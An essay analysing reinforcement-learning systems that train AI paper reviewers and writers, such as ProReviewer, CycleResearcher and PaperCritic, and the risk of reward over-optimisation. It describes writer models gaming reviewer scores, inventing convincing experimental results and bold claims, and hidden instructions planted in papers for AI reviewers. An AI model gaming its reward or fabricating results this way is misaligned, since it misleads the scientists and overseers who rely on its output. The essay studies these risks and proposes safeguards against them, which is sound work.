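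Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, did use human judges. Their system decides at each step which section of the paper to read next and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log. The reward is a weighted sum of four parts: valid actions, a complete review, a language-model judge's rating of technical depth and grounding in the paper, and agreement with the average human score s̄:

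score reward = max(0, 1 − |ŝ − s̄| / 9)

This rule is more lenient than ReviewRL's. A reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would receive a reward of at least 0.78 on any paper with a human average between 3 and 7, so the rule puts little pressure on the model to tell papers apart.

In a blind test on 50 papers, five experienced reviewers preferred ProReviewer's reviews to every competitor's for actionable advice, grounding and technical depth, in 51% to 95% of comparisons. A system running on a model about 50 times larger narrowly beat it on how well the reviews justified their criticisms. ProReviewer also found 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, compared with 21% for the best competitor and 17% for a re-implementation of ReviewRL.

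The human judges confirmed that the system works, but their judgments didn't isolate the effect of the score reward. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the system's design, because a re-implementation of ReviewRL with the same base model and rewards did worse. Reinforcement learning helped largely by fixing the format, raising the share of valid reviews from 29.2% to 98.7%. When the researchers applied the same design to a much larger model without training it, the reviews were at least as good on all four dimensions of quality, but the scores matched human ones less well (0.72 compared with 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Writing a good review and predicting the human score seem to be fairly separate skills.

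Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, left human scores out altogether, because the archived ones date from after the rebuttal and may no longer fit the original review. Their reviewer's reward has four parts:

reward = resemblance + format + tool use + citations

resemblance = 2 × tanh(p / 10)

Here p comes from POLAR-7B, a model that scores how closely a text matches a reference, in this case a human review. The tanh function flattens extreme values. The tool-use reward is highest for one or two literature searches and penalises longer chains, because an agent might otherwise keep searching to avoid writing the review. A review loses a full point if it cites any paper that doesn't appear in the search log.

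The citation rule worked well. The model's score for citing only papers it had actually found rose from −0.82 to 0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect on overall quality is much less clear. Annotators preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained model's in 80% and GPT-5.2's in 90%. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that their models surpass GPT-5, at least for reviews. All the published win rates are multiples of five percentage points, which is consistent with as few as 20 comparisons per system. If there were only 20, the trained model won just one more than the untrained model.

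### Training a writer to please a reviewer

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trained a reviewer, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews. Its average error in predicting paper scores was about 27% smaller than that of individual human reviewers. This result is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer can reduce its average error by keeping its scores near the middle.

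The writer, CycleResearcher, learned to write papers from thousands of accepted machine-learning papers. The researchers then trained it against the reviewer in rounds:

1. The writer gets the reference list of a real paper and writes three new papers from it. There are 4,152 such lists.
2. CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers for each paper and averages their scores.
3. The paper with the highest average becomes the preferred example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example.
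4. The training adjusts the writer to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. An extra term rewards it for reproducing the preferred text, which keeps the training stable.
5. The new writer produces the papers for the next round.

The writing model invents its experimental results to save time. Weng and colleagues disclose this and plan to leave real experiments to separate coding models. Because the results are invented, the reward can only depend on how convincing they look, so the model learns to make them look convincing.

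Suppose each training pair consists of the top- and bottom-scored of three papers. Under the bell-curve assumption, the top-scored paper is better about 74% of the time if scores correlate with quality at 0.5, and 57% of the time if they correlate at 0.15. Over thousands of pairs, random errors in the scores largely cancel out, so the writer can learn something even from a weak signal. But if the reviewer consistently favours a confident tone, each pair pushes the writer slightly further in that direction.

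After training, the papers scored 5.36 on average in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human-written preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. The lead over preprints is 0.12 points, about half of what rephrasing added in *LLM-REVal*, although the reviewer there was a different model. It is also what one would expect if the writer had learned only which features the reviewer scores highly. Weng and colleagues used human judges in part of their evaluation, but the comparison with preprints and accepted papers uses only simulated scores. Blind human reviewers would have to score the same papers before and after training to show whether the training improved anything except the score.

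### The case for using the score as a reward

The best argument for such training is that nothing else gives an inexpensive signal of a whole paper's quality. A program can check whether code runs or whether a method beats a benchmark, but not whether the question was worth asking or whether the experiments support the conclusion. Even a third of the papers in one pass over CycleResearcher's reference lists is more than 4,000, too many for a panel of experts to review in each round of training. A reviewer that is right slightly more often than chance might still improve a weak writer, because a weak writer first has to learn things that both people and models reward, such as including baselines and describing the method fully.

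Human scientists also write for reviewers, and science still works, but their papers go to a few different people each time, and an author who invents results risks a career. A model in training is scored by the same reviewer thousands of times and has no career to lose. The reward will improve its research if the easiest way to raise the score is to run a better experiment, but not if the reviewer's blind spots make it easier to write a bolder abstract or invent a more impressive result. In the *BadScientist* experiments, claiming implausibly large gains was the most successful strategy for fabricated papers.

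### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy score so hard that it keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The standard experiment, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that answer users' requests and did not involve scientific papers. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, then optimised answers against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

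The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are positive constants. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxy models, trained on more labels, allowed more optimisation before the decline. The researchers could locate the peak only because they had the gold model to compare with. A developer training a writer against an AI reviewer has no such model and sees only the proxy score, which gives no warning.

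Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for research papers, with human scores plotted against the reviewer's score as training goes on. The closest evidence is in Su and colleagues' results. Their table of resemblance scores and their human comparisons can be set side by side:

| System | Resemblance to human reviews (POLAR) | Preferred to the human-written review |
| --- | --- | --- |
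| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.26 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | −2.36 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
| InternReviewer (Qwen3-30B, after training) | −0.91 | 85% |

The resemblance score ranks the four systems that weren't trained on it in the same order as the human annotators did. InternReviewer, which was trained on it, has by far the highest resemblance score but comes second with the annotators. Early over-optimisation would look like this, with the proxy no longer predicting human judgment for the one system trained to raise it. But with so few comparisons, the gap between 85% and 90% could easily be chance, so the table is only weak evidence of over-optimisation.

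Developers usually respond to over-optimisation by penalising each trick they notice. Su and colleagues penalise excessive searching and padding with citations. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), which trains a model to reproduce reference scores, adds a length penalty to reduce reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. Such penalties work against known tricks, but the abstract experiments show that ordinary, well-written prose can also raise a score unfairly, and that is hard to penalise.

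### Fresh human checks and mixed panels

The most direct safeguard is to have people judge a sample of papers during training and to stop when the score keeps rising but their judgments no longer improve. This takes many hours of reading, but far fewer than having people replace the AI reviewer. A single check needs about 200 pairs of papers to detect that blind readers prefer the new writer's papers 60% of the time, which is 800 hours of reading at two hours per paper. A smaller sample would detect only large changes.

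Human ratings used to check a system have to stay separate from its training. If a developer tries several versions and keeps whichever one people like best, the developer is also optimizing for human ratings, though much less heavily than training optimizes for reviewer scores. For a system like CycleResearcher, evaluators would also have to inspect the code and rerun some experiments to catch invented results.

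Another proposal is to combine several AI reviewers, so that a trick that works on one fails on the others. This helps more when the reviewers make different errors. If five reviewers' scores each correlate with quality at 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average score correlates with quality at 0.79. If their errors correlate with one another at 0.5, the average reaches only 0.60, and even an unlimited number of reviewers would reach only 0.63.

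AI reviewers share many of their errors. Their criticisms overlap about three times as much as those of human reviewers, and rewritten abstracts that fool one model often fool another. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of reward models on general language tasks. Combining them reduced reward hacking, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but didn't eliminate it, because all the models had some errors in common. Models from different companies are a better choice than several runs of one model. Keeping one reviewer out of the training would also help. If the training reviewers' scores rise and the outside reviewer's don't, the AI writer is probably learning the training reviewers' preferences.

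### Training against attacks and rewarding verified errors

A developer can also train the reviewer to resist manipulation by the writer. SafeReview did this for hidden instructions, with partial success. The same approach could use rewritten or fabricated papers, training the reviewer to give a paper the same score before and after a cosmetic rewrite. Su and colleagues suggest a similar setup for future work, in which reviewers and authors improve by competing with each other. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of training with a writer that produces whole papers.

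Hidden instructions are an easier case, because the right verdict is the one the paper would get without them. When the writer model changes the content as well as the wording, a human again has to judge whether the paper really got better. Otherwise, the writer and reviewer models could drift together towards papers that satisfy the reviewer for reasons no scientist would share.

The last remedy is to drop the overall score and reward specific errors found. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained reviewers this way in a November preprint. A criticism counts as good only if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern that one of the paper's main claims may not hold. The reward is the F1 score, with precision as the share of the review's criticisms that are good and recall as the share of a reference list of good criticisms that it covers:

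reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list for a paper has six good criticisms. A review makes five criticisms, three of them good, and covers two of the six. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.33 and its reward is 0.43. A cautious review with a single good criticism from the list has perfect precision but earns only 0.29. A review with dozens of weak criticisms has low precision. A safe, generic review is much less likely to earn a high reward under this scheme than under one that rewards matching a score near the middle of the scale.

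The reference criticisms come from a labelled set of about 23,000 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions. People wrote 62% of the full set and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. About 27% of the set counted as good. Ryu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model beat frontier models on held-out ICLR papers, and that the training also improved its performance on *Nature*-family papers, code review and legal contracts.

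Calling these errors "verified" overstates the evidence, though, because language models did the verifying. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the main results, so the trained model may have learned to match GPT-5.4's judgments as well as to review papers better. Ryu and colleagues report that the gains hold with a different model as grader. They also had three experts label 226 criticisms, and the experts agreed with the model (0.624) about as much as with one another (0.597).

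These figures are correlations, so they don't show whether the model is as strict as people are. It marked 45% of the criticisms as not sound, a category that includes uncertain cases. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists judged that 79% of the criticisms from even the lowest-rated human reviewers were correct. Conference reviewers may make more mistakes than reviewers for *Nature* journals, but the model could also be rejecting many valid points. If so, the trained reviewer would learn not to make them.

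Planted errors avoid this problem but cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. ProReviewer's detection rate was 27%, so a reviewer of that size still misses many errors.

PaperCritic trains a reviewer, whose judgments could then be used to train a writer. Rewarding the writer for papers with few serious errors would encourage it to run its experiments properly, at least if the reviewer could read the code. It would also encourage the writer to claim as little as possible, since modest claims give the reviewer less to criticize. The developer would have to add a reward for claims worth checking, but judging whether a claim matters is the part of reviewing that scientists most often found lacking in AI reviewers.
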